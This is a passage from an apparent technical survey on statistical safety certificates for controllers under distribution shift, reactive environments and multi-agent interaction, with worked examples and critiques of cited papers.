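That radius must also cover sampling error, because the recorded samples only approximate P. *Tractable reformulations of DRO problems over structured optimal transport ambiguity sets* (2025) notes that balls guaranteed to contain the true distribution suffer from the curse of dimensionality. In general, the necessary radius shrinks like N^(−1/n) in n dimensions, for n above two. Halving the radius takes 64 times as many samples in six dimensions, and a 100-step disturbance sequence has at least 100 dimensions. Boskos, Cortés and Martínez (2024), in *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems*, build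 such balls for time-varying linear systems from noisy, partial measurements of the state.

### A PAC-Bayes bound that allows for shift

Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, published in April, add a Wasserstein ball to a PAC-Bayes bound. If the controller's cost has Lipschitz constant L with respect to the disturbance sequence, moving the sequences by θ on average changes the average cost by at most Lθ. With confidence 1 − β, the average cost for every distribution in the ball is at most

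average cost on the data + Lθ + a term that shrinks as the number of recorded sequences grows.

All three terms are averages over the controllers in the posterior. For a linear system, L is the largest factor by which the closed loop can amplify a disturbance sequence. Training can reduce L because it depends on the controller, whereas the total variation penalty ρ is the same for all controllers facing the same disturbances. Herceg and Antunes minimise the whole bound, which favours controllers with a smaller L.

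The experiment used a system with two state variables over ten steps, with β = 0.05 and θ = 0.08. The test distribution had a different mean from the training distribution. The average test cost exceeded the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound at every dataset size but always stayed within the new bound. The controllers trained with the new bound also had a lower average cost under the shift.

The shift was large. The ball's radius of 0.08 is almost as large as the length of a typical disturbance sequence in the training data, about 0.094. But Herceg and Antunes chose a shift that stayed inside the ball, so the theorem already guaranteed the result up to the 5% error probability. The experiment doesn't show how to find θ for a real machine.

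The method needs a linear system with known dynamics, and it bounds an average cost. The probability of a collision doesn't fit this framework directly. An arbitrarily small change in a disturbance can turn a near miss into a collision, so no finite L exists.

### Conformal prediction when the data shift

Robust conformal prediction protects against a shift of known size by using a higher quantile. If the distribution of scores moves by at most ρ, the engineer computes the margin for ε − ρ instead of ε. With 1,000 calibration scores, ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.02, the margin becomes the 971st smallest score instead of the 951st. The method fails when ρ is ε or more, because no finite margin is then guaranteed to suffice.

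Adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't require any limit on the shift. It adjusts the margin after each prediction. Let ε_t be the error level that determines the margin at step t, and let m_t be 1 if the prediction error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. The update is

ε_{t+1} = ε_t + γ(ε − m_t),

where γ is a small step size. A miss lowers ε_t and widens the next margin, and a success narrows it slightly. If ε_t reaches zero or less, the margin is infinite and a miss is impossible.

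Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average of m_t = ε + (ε_1 − ε_{T+1}) / (γT).

Since ε_t cannot fall below −γ, the share of misses is at most ε + (ε_1 + γ)/(γT). With ε = ε_1 = 0.05, γ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, this bound is 5.06%. The proof uses only arithmetic, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses the data.

However, the guarantee is an average over time and doesn't cover any particular step. Suppose the car updates its margin ten times a second and pedestrians behave predictably. After 1,900 steps without a miss, or just over three minutes, ε_t reaches 1 and the margin shrinks to zero. The predictions could then miss more than a hundred times in a row, for over ten seconds, without violating the guarantee.

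The method needs feedback after every step on whether the prediction was right. When the margin becomes infinite, the car has no safe way to continue, so it needs a fallback such as stopping.

### Monitoring and recertification

A monitor can track the inputs, the outcomes or both. Inputs are easy to collect, but a monitor that tracks only inputs can't detect when the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes, as happens when brakes wear. Priye and colleagues simulated this kind of shift by turning some of the classifier's confident, correct answers into errors. They point out that reweighting can't correct for such a shift, because the distribution of the inputs hasn't changed.

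The monitor checked two signals at 40 points in time and obtained the correct answers for 5% of the traffic. At a shift of 2.5%, it raised an alarm within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time, so the system would usually have continued to rely on an outdated certificate.

Small shifts are hard for any monitor to detect. Suppose a car's failure rate rises from 1% to 2%. To have a 90% chance of noticing this, with a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, an engineer has to check nearly 3,000 runs. By then the fleet will have had almost 30 additional failures. If the engineer can check only 5% of runs, there will be more than 500 additional failures.

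After an alarm, fresh data from the new distribution can support a new certificate without assumptions about the shift. Priye and colleagues recalibrated their classifiers on newly labelled requests. At a shift of 5%, this restored the share of correct answers to 91.3%, but the system answered only 51.7% of requests. At 10%, no threshold passed the test and the system stopped answering.

The number of samples needed for recertification rises steeply as a system's true error rate approaches its limit. Priye and colleagues calculate the number for fifty groups of users, each with its own certificate and an error limit of 10%. For an 80% chance of passing, a group needs 450 answered examples if its true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%. A system that has drifted towards its limit therefore needs many more examples than a new one with a comfortable margin.

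The same holds for rollouts. A car whose failure rate has risen to 0.5% still meets a 1% limit, but it would complete 1,375 runs without a failure only about once in a thousand attempts. At β = 10^-6, a test of 10,000 runs allows about 55 failures, and the car has roughly a four-in-five chance of passing it. That test takes ten days at a thousand encounters a day, and the brakes continue to wear during that time.

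## Environments that react to the certified controller

Pedestrians' habits depend on how cars behave, whereas snow falls and brakes wear whichever controller the car uses. Suppose an engineer records a month of encounters with a cautious controller x and uses them to design a faster controller y. The certificate for y is correct among pedestrians who are used to x, but it no longer covers them once they get used to y after y is deployed. The engineer can record another month with y, but if those recordings lead to a new controller, the same problem returns.

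A simulator that reproduces the reaction correctly would solve this, because the engineer could run y in it. But when nobody knows how people will react, data exist only for controllers already in use.

From here on, x and y stand for controllers, each described by d parameters, and no longer for states. Let P_x be the distribution of scenarios when x is deployed. Because it changes with x, it is called a decision-dependent distribution. The probability that y fails in the environment created by x is

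V_x(y) = P_x( g(y, δ) > 0 ).

The scenario theorem bounds V_x(y), but the engineer needs a bound on V_y(y). *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same distinction for prediction models and uses the term "decoupled performative risk" for the loss of one model under the distribution that another model induces.

### Stable decisions

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the general theory of models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. A model is performatively stable if it is the best choice for the distribution that its own deployment creates. The obvious way to look for one is to deploy a model, collect data, refit and deploy again.

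For example, suppose a car leaves a margin of r metres around each pedestrian's predicted position. Let T(r) be the margin that would cover 95% of pedestrians when the car actually uses r. A margin is stable if T(r) = r. If pedestrians step further aside when the car passes closer, T might be

T(r) = 1.5 − 0.5r,

and the stable margin is one metre. A car that starts with two metres collects data that call for 0.5. With a margin of 0.5, pedestrians react more strongly and the car needs 1.25. The next margins are 1.25, 0.875 and 1.06, which approach one metre, but every second margin is too small while the car is using it.

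With a stronger reaction, T(r) = 2.2 − 1.2r, the stable margin is still one metre, but refitting moves away from it. Starting at 1.1, successive refits give margins of 0.88, 1.14, 0.83 and 1.21. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards at no less than some fixed rate) and the distribution reacts weakly enough. If any of these conditions fails, refitting may not converge.

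A stable decision may not be the best one. Suppose pedestrians walk predictably when they are used to a one-metre margin, so one metre is enough, but wander when they are used to two metres, so the car needs two. Both margins are stable. If the car starts at two metres, its data will keep confirming that it needs two and never show that one would have worked.

Later work makes refitting more reliable. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) reuses data from earlier deployments, which gives convergence for a broader class of problems. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) optimises each new decision for the worst distribution in a set around the previous one. Both papers address expected loss, whereas a safety certificate needs a bound on the probability of failure.

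### Scenario programs in a reacting environment

In *Performative Scenario Optimization*, Zhu and Han (2026) bring this feedback into the scenario approach. They look for a decision x* that is safe in the environment it creates and has the lowest objective value of all decisions y that would be safe there, meaning those with V_{x*}(y) ≤ ε.

They state that such a fixed point exists whenever P_x changes continuously with x and every environment has at least one safe decision, along with some technical conditions. These conditions do not guarantee a fixed point. For example, suppose a delivery robot can drive anywhere from one metre left of a corridor's centre (−1) to one metre right of it (+1), and must not be blocked in more than 5% of runs. Onlookers gather on the side it usually takes. If the robot usually drives at x, an onlooker blocks the right side in a fraction 0.04 + 0.025x of runs,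 and the robot can then pass only if it keeps about half a metre or more to the left of centre. In a further fraction 0.04 − 0.025x, an onlooker blocks the left side, and the robot must keep about the same distance to the right.

In data from a robot that keeps to the far right, onlookers block the right side in 6.5% of runs and the left in 1.5%, so the engineer moves the robot to the left. The onlookers follow, and now they block the left side in 6.5% of runs and the right in 1.5%. If the robot keeps to the centre, an onlooker on either side blocks it, which happens in 8% of runs. No position meets the 5% limit in the environment it creates, although the onlookers' reaction is smooth and every environment has a safe position.

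The proof relies on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires the set of best decisions in each environment to be convex. Zhu and Han don't show that it is. When the robot usually drives in the centre, its safe positions are on the two sides with none between them, so they don't form a convex set.

At update t of Zhu and Han's algorithm, the engineer deploys x_t, draws N_t scenarios from P_{x_t}, solves the scenario program and deploys the solution as x_{t+1}. To study convergence, Zhu and Han first replace the scenario program with the exact chance-constrained problem. Suppose changing the deployed decision by some distance changes the next exact solution by at most K times that distance. If K is below 1, there is exactly one fixed point, and after t updates the distance to it is at most K^t times the initial distance.

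Zhu and Han argue that K is small when the environment reacts weakly, the cost function is strongly convex and the constraint leaves some slack. Their proof has a gap. It shows that if the deployed decision changes by a small distance Δ, the cost changes by at most a multiple of Δ. Strong convexity then bounds the squared distance between the two solutions by a multiple of Δ, so the distance could be as large as a multiple of √Δ, which is much larger than Δ when Δ is small. An engineer therefore has to establish K < 1 in some other way.

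### Why the sample size grows with ln t

Every update carries some chance of an unrepresentative batch. If that chance stayed the same, bad batches would keep occurring. Zhu and Han therefore let the error probability shrink fast enough that its sum over all updates is finite. The sample size N_t depends only on the logarithm of the error probability, so it can grow as slowly as ln t.

For example, suppose update t is assigned an error probability of β/(t(t+1)), as in repeated retraining. With d = 5, ε = 0.05 and β = 10^-6, the explicit rule for convex programs requires 781 scenarios for the first update and 1,122 for the hundredth.

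These samples keep each solution safe in the environment that produced them, but they don't make the decisions converge to x*. Zhu and Han assume that the scenario solution approaches the exact solution as N grows. With a fixed ε above zero, it generally doesn't, because the program enforces every sampled constraint. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, the exact solution is 0.95, while the largest of N scores approaches 1. The algorithm's decisions therefore become more conservative than the problem requires. If the scores have no upper limit, the decisions never converge.

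Discarding about a fraction ε of the samples at each update would fix this in the one-variable case, where the solution is then a quantile. Convergence would still be slow, because the error shrinks like 1/√N. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and with N_t proportional to ln t, an error reached after 100 updates would be halved only after 100 million.

The paper's numerical example refits a linear filter that detects harmful requests to a language model as senders reword them, but the formula for the senders' reaction makes those requests easier to detect.

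### Safety before convergence

The scenario theorem in Zhu and Han's paper covers V_x(y), the failure probability in the old environment. They also assume that changing the deployed controller from x to y changes the failure probability of any fixed design by at most L_P times the distance between x and y. Applying this to y itself gives

V_y(y) ≤ V_x(y) + L_P · ‖y − x‖ ≤ ε + L_P · ‖y − x‖.

This is the total variation bound for shifted distributions, except that the size of the shift now depends on the engineer's choice of controller. With ε = 0.05, L_P = 0.5 and an update of length 0.2, the deployed controller may fail in up to 15% of runs, three times the certified rate. If each update is half as long as the one before, the bound falls to 10%, 7.5% and then 6.25%, and reaches 5% only in the limit.

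An engineer who needs the violation probability to stay within 5% at every update can limit how far each update moves the decision. Adding the constraint ‖y − x‖ ≤ 0.05 keeps a convex program convex, so the scenario theorem still applies. The environment's reaction then adds at most 0.025 to the violation probability, and certifying the remaining 0.025 takes about twice as many samples as certifying 0.05. Moving a total distance of 1 takes at least 20 such updates, and there may be no safe decision within the permitted distance.

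L_P is also hard to measure. Doing so requires deploying different controllers and comparing the results, but the certificate was supposed to show that the controllers were safe before they were deployed.

Experiments confirm that a controller can get worse before it gets better. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) simulate two vehicles that must get past each other. One repeatedly recalibrates the margin it leaves around the other's predicted position. The target is for at most 15% of positions to fall outside the margin. The table shows the results of each round in 200 test runs.

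| Round | Positions outside the margin | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no margin | – | 42.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 12.25% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 12.35% | 0.5% |

The first margin was far too large because it came from vehicles driving without one. The second came from data collected while vehicles used that oversized margin, and it was too small. Binny and Dixit prove convergence if the combined effect of calibration and reaction is a contraction, and they guarantee safety only at the fixed point. When three vehicles all used calibrated margins, a single calibration left 40.4% of positions outside the margins, compared with a target of 10%. Four rounds reduced this to 11.0%, but the margins began to change again with further rounds. Binny and Dixit conclude that the fixed point is unstable.

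### Enlarging the radius before each update

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) aim for a guarantee at every update. A fixed predictor gives the pedestrian's expected path. A run's score is the largest distance at any step between the expected and actual paths. The car plans a route that would be safe for every pedestrian path within radius r of the expected one.

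In episode j, the car drives plan π_j many times, and the engineer takes a high quantile q_j of the scores. This radius is valid for π_j. To make it valid for the next plan, imagine that the same pedestrian, with the same intentions and the same random disturbances, meets π_{j+1} instead. Suppose no action changes by more than ‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖, and that the pedestrian's path then moves by at most S_T times this amount, where S_T is a sensitivity constant for a run of T steps. The score rises by no more than the path moves, so it is enough to choose

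r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + S_T · ‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖.

The new plan depends on the new radius, so r_{j+1} appears on both sides. A computer can search for the smallest radius that satisfies the inequality, solving the planning problem for each candidate. Alternatively, suppose that changing the radius by one metre changes the plan by at most L_U, and write κ = S_T · L_U. Then it is enough that

r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ · |r_{j+1} − r_j|.

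If q_j is at most r_j, the radius can shrink. The absolute value is then r_j − r_{j+1}, and solving for the smallest radius gives

r_{j+1} = (q_j + κ·r_j) / (1 + κ).

If q_j is greater than r_j, the radius has to grow, and for κ < 1 the smallest solution is

r_{j+1} = (q_j − κ·r_j) / (1 − κ).

In the example with T(r) = 1.5 − 0.5r, plain recalibration cut the margin from two metres to 0.5, when 1.25 was needed. With κ = 0.5, the first formula gives (0.5 + 1)/1.5 = 1 metre, which is exactly enough because pedestrians here react as strongly as κ allows, in the harmful direction. If they react in the other direction, with T(r) = 0.5 + 0.5r, the formula gives 1.67 metres when 1.33 would be enough.

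The experiment with quadcopters (small drones with four rotors) starts with r_0 = 8 metres, κ = 0.6 and a quantile of 1.31 metres, so

r_1 = (1.31 + 0.6 · 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres,

which matches the published value. If the quantile had stayed at 1.31, the radius would have been 1.36 metres after five updates. The published figure is about 1.02, so the neighbouring drones must have become more predictable as the radius shrank.

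### A pedestrian and five quadcopters

In the first study, a car drives past a pedestrian, who moves away faster the closer the car is. The predictor does not account for this reaction. The target is for the pedestrian to stay within the radius in at least 90% of each episode's 1,000 runs, with 95% confidence per episode.

With the correction, the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres, and both coverage (the share of pedestrians inside the radius) and the share of safe runs met the target. Without it, coverage fell to almost zero in the early episodes and recovered only after the radius had mostly stopped changing. Two methods that calibrated a single time settled at a radius of about 0.54 metres, which allowed more efficient routes, but their coverage also fell to almost zero.

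A pedestrian outside the radius hasn't necessarily been hit. In this simulation, pedestrians leave the expected path to get out of the car's way. The sharp drop in coverage still shows that the certificate was wrong, and that error matters more when people react by stepping closer to the car.

In the second study, a quadcopter flies among five others controlled by learned policies. With the correction, the radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre, and a measure of progress towards the goal rose from 1.6 to 2.68. More than 90% of runs stayed within the radius. But none of the four methods compared had any collisions, including the one without the correction.

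Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the five neighbours had trained with other drones that all tried to avoid collisions. The neighbours therefore flew as if every drone would be cautious, and changing one drone's plan altered their flight very little. The study shows that the method can reduce an overly large radius, but it is a weak test of whether the correction is needed.

The calibration with five neighbours also does not give the intended guarantee for all five at once. The engineer computes a separate quantile for each neighbour and uses the largest. But if each neighbour leaves the radius in up to 10% of runs, at least one may do so in up to 50%. The engineer would get the intended guarantee by scoring each run by the largest error among the five and taking one quantile of those scores.

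### How large the sensitivity constant is

The guarantee depends on an upper bound on S_T, although the method is meant for people whose reactions are unknown. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive S_T from the Lipschitz constants of a single step. The car study is simple enough for this derivation.

A run has 50 steps of a tenth of a second. Changing the car's speed by one metre per second at every step moves it by up to five metres. If car and pedestrian stay at least 0.8 metres apart, each step passes on up to 7.62% of the car's displacement to the pedestrian, and any existing displacement of the pedestrian grows by a factor of up to 1.0762. Adding this up over the run gives

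S_T = 5 · 0.0762 · (1 + 1.0762 + … + 1.0762^49) ≈ 192.

A speed change of 0.1 metres per second would therefore add 19 metres to the radius. But the simulated pedestrian never moves away from the car faster than one metre per second, so over five seconds the reaction can shift the path by at most ten metres. At distances below 0.8 metres, the Lipschitz constant grows without limit, because the direction of the reaction reverses as the car passes through the pedestrian's position.

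The planner also contributes to κ. When the radius determines the route, enlarging it by a metre moves the route by at least a metre within five seconds, which requires a speed change of at least 0.2 metres per second. With S_T = 192, κ is then at least 38. Each episode would shrink the radius by at most 1/39 of its distance to the quantile. If the quantile ever exceeded the radius, the inequality would have no solution.

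Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that this formula grows exponentially with the length of the run. They suggest estimating the constants from data instead, by trying a range of radii and taking the steepest change. This adds another error probability to β and requires further assumptions about how densely the trials cover the possibilities.

The constant can be small when a system damps its own deviations. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, apply nearly the same update to teams of robots. In one test, three light and three heavy drones carry a load together, and each class has its own margin for errors in the force its drones apply. They derive constants of 0.106 and 0.324 for the two classes from known limits on the drones' physics, and every change they measured was below these constants.

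After five rounds of 500 missions, the margins covered 99.9% of missions for the light drones and 96.1% for the heavy ones, against a target of 90%. The method scores whole missions, so it allows errors within a team to depend on each other. If the update has no solution, the robots return to their initial margins.

### The starting plan and fixed action sequences

Both methods need an initial margin that is already safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues expect that a large enough radius will usually provide one, but on a narrow street such a radius may leave the car no route. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also starts from a safe policy, and adds that the density ratios needed for reweighting old data are hard to evaluate in practice.

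Starting with a parked car is safe but not useful, because the data would show how pedestrians walk past a parked car, and any plan that gets the car down the street is a large change from standing still. The correction S_T · ‖π_1 − π_0‖ would therefore be large.

The theory also assumes that the car chooses all its actions before the run begins. But a real car brakes when it sees a pedestrian step off the kerb, so its actions depend on the pedestrian's path. A comparison of two plans must then account for feedback between the car and the pedestrian, since a change in the pedestrian's path alters the car's actions, which alter the path again. The constant S_T does not include this feedback.

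### When the radius converges

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove convergence only for κ < 1/3. Let r* be the stable radius. Their proof uses a single worst-case factor for every update, by which the distance to r* may be multiplied:

2κ / (1 − κ),

and this is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. In the quadcopter study, κ is 0.6 and the factor is 3, so the theorem doesn't apply there. The safety guarantee for each episode doesn't need this condition.

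The condition is also stricter than necessary, because the factor above comes from the formula for a growing radius. When the radius shrinks, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.75 for κ = 0.6 and below 1 for every κ < 1. With exact quantiles, a radius that starts above r* never falls below it. The quantile can be at most κ(r_j − r*) below r*, and the term κ·r_j in the update offsets exactly that difference. The radius therefore keeps shrinking towards r*.

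Sampling error can push the radius below r*. With κ = 0.6, the next update may then overshoot r* by three times the shortfall, plus an amount that depends on the new sampling error. After that, the radius starts shrinking again. If the sampling error goes to zero, the radius converges for any κ below 1.

### Confidence over many updates

A misleading batch of runs affects only the next plan, because the following certificate uses new data. But an engineer who wants every certificate to be correct has to combine their error probabilities.

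The car study has 20 episodes with an error probability of 0.05 each. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add these up to get 1, so their joint guarantee holds with a confidence of at least zero. But each certificate is correct with probability at least 95% whatever happened in earlier episodes, so multiplying shows that all 20 are correct with probability at least 0.95^20, or about 36%. Their theorem on convergence over infinitely many episodes also has a confidence bound no better than zero if the error probability stays constant.

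With enough runs, dividing 0.05 by 20 solves this and makes the certificate only slightly more conservative. For 1,000 runs per episode, their formula sets the radius to the 939th smallest score at an error probability of 0.05, and to the 955th at 0.0025. If the number of episodes is open-ended, the j-th certificate can be assigned an error probability of 0.05/(j(j+1)), and the radius is then the 968th smallest score by the 20th episode.

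The formula requires at least 300 runs to give a finite radius at 0.0025, but the quadcopter study has only 200 per episode. The exact binomial count, which Cherenson and Panagou use, needs only 57. Their 95% confidence applies separately to each round and each class of drone, so a joint statement about five rounds and two classes has at least 59% confidence.

*Performative Risk Control* (2025) likewise aims to keep the risk below its limit throughout the updates, and tests its method on credit default predictions.

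### Testing a controller in its own environment

An engineer can avoid these constants by certifying the controller after the environment has reacted. The car drives with a human supervisor until pedestrians have got used to it. The engineer then freezes the controller and applies the usual test with 1,375 clean runs, which now bounds V_y(y). Every run in which the supervisor has to step in counts as a failure.

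The runs before that point have no certificate, so safety depends on the supervisor. A certificate from a small trial may not hold once the whole fleet switches over. If only one car in a hundred uses the new controller, pedestrians' habits will mostly reflect the other 99. Increasing the controller's share of the fleet in stages limits each change, but at every stage the engineer has to wait until pedestrians have adapted before collecting new runs.

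## Several agents that learn at the same time

When several controllers share a warehouse or a street, each one is part of the others' environment. If they all keep learning, each controller's distribution of rollouts changes, even while that controller itself stays the same.

Let m agents have controllers π_1, …, π_m, and let x_t again be the state. The joint rollout distribution has the same product form as for one controller, except that each transition depends on the actions of all the agents:

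T(x_{t+1} | x_t, π_1(x_t), …, π_m(x_t)).

A certificate based on joint rollouts therefore covers one particular team.

### One agent, every agent or the whole team

Let V_i be the probability that agent i fails in a run, and V the probability that at least one agent fails. Garatti and colleagues call these the individual risks and the joint risk. They satisfy

largest V_i ≤ V ≤ V_1 + … + V_m.

If ten agents each fail in 1% of runs, the team's failure rate can range from 1%, if they always fail together, to 10%, if no two fail in the same run. Certifying each agent at ε = 0.01 therefore allows a joint risk of up to 10%. To guarantee 1% for the team by adding up individual risks, each agent needs ε = 0.001, which takes 13,809 runs without a failure at β = 10^-6.

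An engineer who can observe the whole team doesn't need this union bound. They can count a run as a failure if any agent fails, and then 1,375 clean runs certify V ≤ 0.01.

Sometimes each agent's owner keeps its own records and sees only its own failures. Suppose each of the ten owners has N separate runs of the same frozen team, and no owner's agent failed in its own records. The datasets are independent, so the probability of this is

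(1 − V_1)^N · … · (1 − V_10)^N ≤ exp(−N · (V_1 + … + V_10)) ≤ exp(−N · V).

If N = 1,382, a team whose joint risk is above 1% passes with probability below 10^-6, so each owner needs only 1,382 clean runs instead of 13,809. All ten risks could be close to their individual limits only if all ten datasets were misleading at once, which is extremely unlikely.

Garatti and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for decisions fitted to the agents' data. Separate certificates bound each individual risk, and their collective certificate also rules out the case where all the risks are close to their bounds at once. They still assume that all samples are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the support constraints alone reproduce the decision.

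Fitting a design takes more samples than testing one. If each of ten agents has five adjustable parameters, a joint convex program has 50 variables. At ε = 0.01 and β = 10^-6, the explicit rule then requires 12,764 samples, compared with 3,764 for a single agent. Ten separate programs, each certified at ε/10 and β/10, would need 42,237. If no agent's objective or constraints involve another agent's parameters, the joint program has the same solution as the ten separate ones, so the engineer can solve the small programs and still use the joint count.

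### Games with sampled constraints

The agents may also have conflicting goals. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can lower its cost by changing only its own decision. *The scenario approach meets uncertain variational inequalities and game theory* (Paccagnan and Campi, 2019) extends the scenario theorem to such equilibria.

The samples δ_i are shared uncertainties, such as electricity demand on past days, drawn independently from a distribution that the agents' decisions don't affect. The agents use the samples to reach an equilibrium, and the certificate gives an upper bound on the probability that a new δ violates a constraint at that equilibrium.

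An equilibrium generally doesn't minimise a single objective, so Paccagnan and Campi describe it by a variational inequality. Let z contain the decisions of all agents, and let F(z) contain the gradient of each agent's cost with respect to its own decisions. When each agent's cost is convex in its own decisions and the constraints apply to each agent separately, z* is an equilibrium exactly when

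F(z*) · (z − z*) ≥ 0 for every z that satisfies all the sampled constraints.

In other words, no permitted change in an agent's own decision would start to lower its cost.

The proof of the scenario bound needs a unique solution that satisfies every sampled constraint and that the support constraints alone reproduce. The solution doesn't have to be optimal, so agents can respond to the samples selfishly. The bound applies to their bargaining as it does to any other algorithm that turns data into a decision and meets these conditions.

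With convex constraints, there are still at most as many support constraints as variables. The equilibrium z* also minimises the linear function F(z*) · z, and this linear problem has at most as many support constraints as variables. Removing any other constraint leaves z* optimal for the linear problem, so the inequality above still holds and z* is still an equilibrium. Since the equilibrium is unique, the agents' decisions don't change.

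Applying the ordinary theorem to one agent while holding the others' decisions fixed would be a mistake. A sample that doesn't constrain that agent directly may change another agent's decision, which changes what is best for the first agent. The theorem for the whole game counts such samples.

In Paccagnan and Campi's example, 100 electricity buyers each plan 24 hours of purchases to minimise their worst bill over 500 sampled demand profiles. The game has 2,500 variables, counting one bill limit per buyer, so a bound based on the number of variables is useless with 500 samples. But only three to seven samples were support constraints. With seven support constraints and β = 10^-6, the certificate limits each buyer's risk of a bill higher than the worst sampled one to 6.49%.

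The true risks were between 0.11% and 0.16%. Much of the gap between these and the certified bounds comes from the small dataset, since with 500 samples the bound can't go below 2.7% at this confidence, even for a decision fixed in advance. The joint risk was only about 0.17%, because a day that is expensive for one buyer is expensive for nearly all of them. Adding up the 100 individual risks would have given more than 11%.

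### Whether an equilibrium survives new data

The certificate in *Probably Approximately Correct Nash Equilibrium Learning* (Fele and Margellos, 2019) bounds the probability of a different event, that the agents' decision stops being an equilibrium when one more scenario is added. The agents minimise costs that include a worst case over the sampled scenarios. The same bound applies to the probability that the uncertain part of the cost exceeds its worst sampled value.

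When a game has several equilibria, Fele and Margellos choose the one with the smallest norm. The certificate covers that equilibrium, but agents that use another selection rule may not play it.

One way to find the complexity without solving the game hundreds of times is to add a player who weights the scenarios to maximise the agents' uncertain cost. Under certain uniqueness conditions, the scenarios with positive weight reproduce the equilibrium, so their number can serve as the complexity.

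Fele and Margellos tested this on 20 electric cars that plan their charging over 24 hours, with 500 price scenarios and β = 10^-6. The complexity was between four and nine, and the certified ε was between 8.1% and 12.1%. Out of a million new scenarios, 1.0% to 1.3% changed the equilibrium. Their formula for computing a bound in advance depends on the number of variables, which is (24 + 1) · 20 = 500. This equals the number of samples, so the formula gives ε = 1. The example doesn't necessarily satisfy the uniqueness conditions, but in their simulations the selected scenarios still reproduced the equilibrium.

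*A posteriori probabilistic feasibility guarantees for Nash equilibria in uncertain multi-agent games* (2020) extends the approach to general uncertain constraints. *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2025) covers problems whose objective is nonconvex for the side minimising it and nonconcave for the side maximising it. It gives guarantees for global solutions and for approximately stationary points.

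### Agents that stray from the equilibrium

People and machines don't always play the computed equilibrium. Pantazis, Fele and Margellos (2023), in *A priori data-driven robustness guarantees on strategic deviations from generalised Nash equilibria*, point out that a certificate for a single equilibrium doesn't cover deviations from it. They instead certify the set of all decisions within distance ρ of the equilibrium that satisfy the sampled constraints.

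A sampled constraint that cuts through this region helps determine its shape, even if it doesn't affect the equilibrium, so it must count towards the complexity. If at most M constraints cut through the region, the theorem for convex programs applies with M added to the number of variables. For 50 variables and M = 10, the explicit rule gives 14,764 samples instead of 12,764.

The engineer chooses M in advance. The algorithm then tightens the remaining constraints so that they stay clear of the region, which can make the equilibrium less efficient. In the paper's example with 50 agents, a smaller M led to fewer violations and a higher total cost.

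The certificate still holds as the agents keep learning, provided they stay in the region, because the samples don't depend on their decisions. But the constraints must be linear in the decisions, and the equilibrium must be unique. A neural controller generally doesn't meet these conditions, because its weights affect a rollout nonlinearly.

### Barrier functions combined with sampled rollouts

In a scenario game, the decision z appears explicitly in the constraints, so an engineer can evaluate a new decision on old samples. But with interacting robots, the engineer usually has to run the team again to evaluate a new one.

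Margapuri, Kazanjian and Kosaraju (2025), in *Hybrid Safety Verification of Multi-Agent Systems using ψ-Weighted CBFs and PAC Guarantees*, combine rollouts with control barrier functions. A control barrier function h is at least zero in safe states, and the controller chooses actions that stop it from falling below zero. For each pair of agents, the paper uses

h + ψ · A · (u_i − u_j),

where u_i and u_j are the agents' actions and A is a vector pointing from agent j to agent i that shrinks with distance. The extra term is larger when nearby agents steer away from each other. At every step, the controllers solve a small optimisation problem to find the least effort that satisfies the conditions for all pairs. They don't learn, so the study tests a fixed team.

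Without disturbances, these conditions keep every pair safe if they can be satisfied throughout the run. When there are disturbances, Margapuri and colleagues use rollouts to bound the risk. They simulated teams of two and three agents at three noise levels, with 100 groups of 50 rollouts for each setting. They counted a rollout as a violation if any pair's safety margin fell below a tenth of the largest margin observed, so the count includes near misses. Violations occurred in 2.8% to 9.1% of rollouts with two agents and in 6.5% to 10.2% with three.

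The certified bound is the observed violation rate plus a term for sampling error. With 50 rollouts and β = 0.1, that term is at least 0.143, even if no rollout fails. Using the exact count would give a bound of 0.045 for a group without violations.

The paper also reports how often each bound was "satisfied", but these figures seem to come from comparing the observed violation rate with the sampling-error term alone. For example, with two agents at the lowest noise level, it lists a scenario bound of 0.046 as satisfied in 84% of groups, which is also the probability that a group of 50 has at most two violations when the violation rate is 2.8%. The value 0.046 is the bound for a group with no violations, so the comparison doesn't show that scenario bounds fail.

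The samples don't fully meet the theorem's premises either. The disturbances are independent, but dividing every margin by the largest one observed makes the scores depend on one another. Fixing the divisor beforehand would solve this problem and let the engineer pool the 100 groups. With 140 violations in 5,000 rollouts, the exact count gives an upper bound of about 3.1% on the violation probability at the same confidence.

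In a separate test, raising ψ from 0 to 10 reduced the violation rate from 9% to 3% for two agents and from 20% to 14% for three. Each figure comes from only 100 rollouts, so this is weak evidence that the extra term helps.

### Certificates for trained teams

In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) certify agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each agent has a goal that depends on the whole run, such as reaching a target without ever colliding, and a required probability of success. After training, they freeze all the agents and collect n fresh rollouts.

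They can check the same rollouts against every agent's goal. Dividing β among m agents gives each estimate a margin of error of

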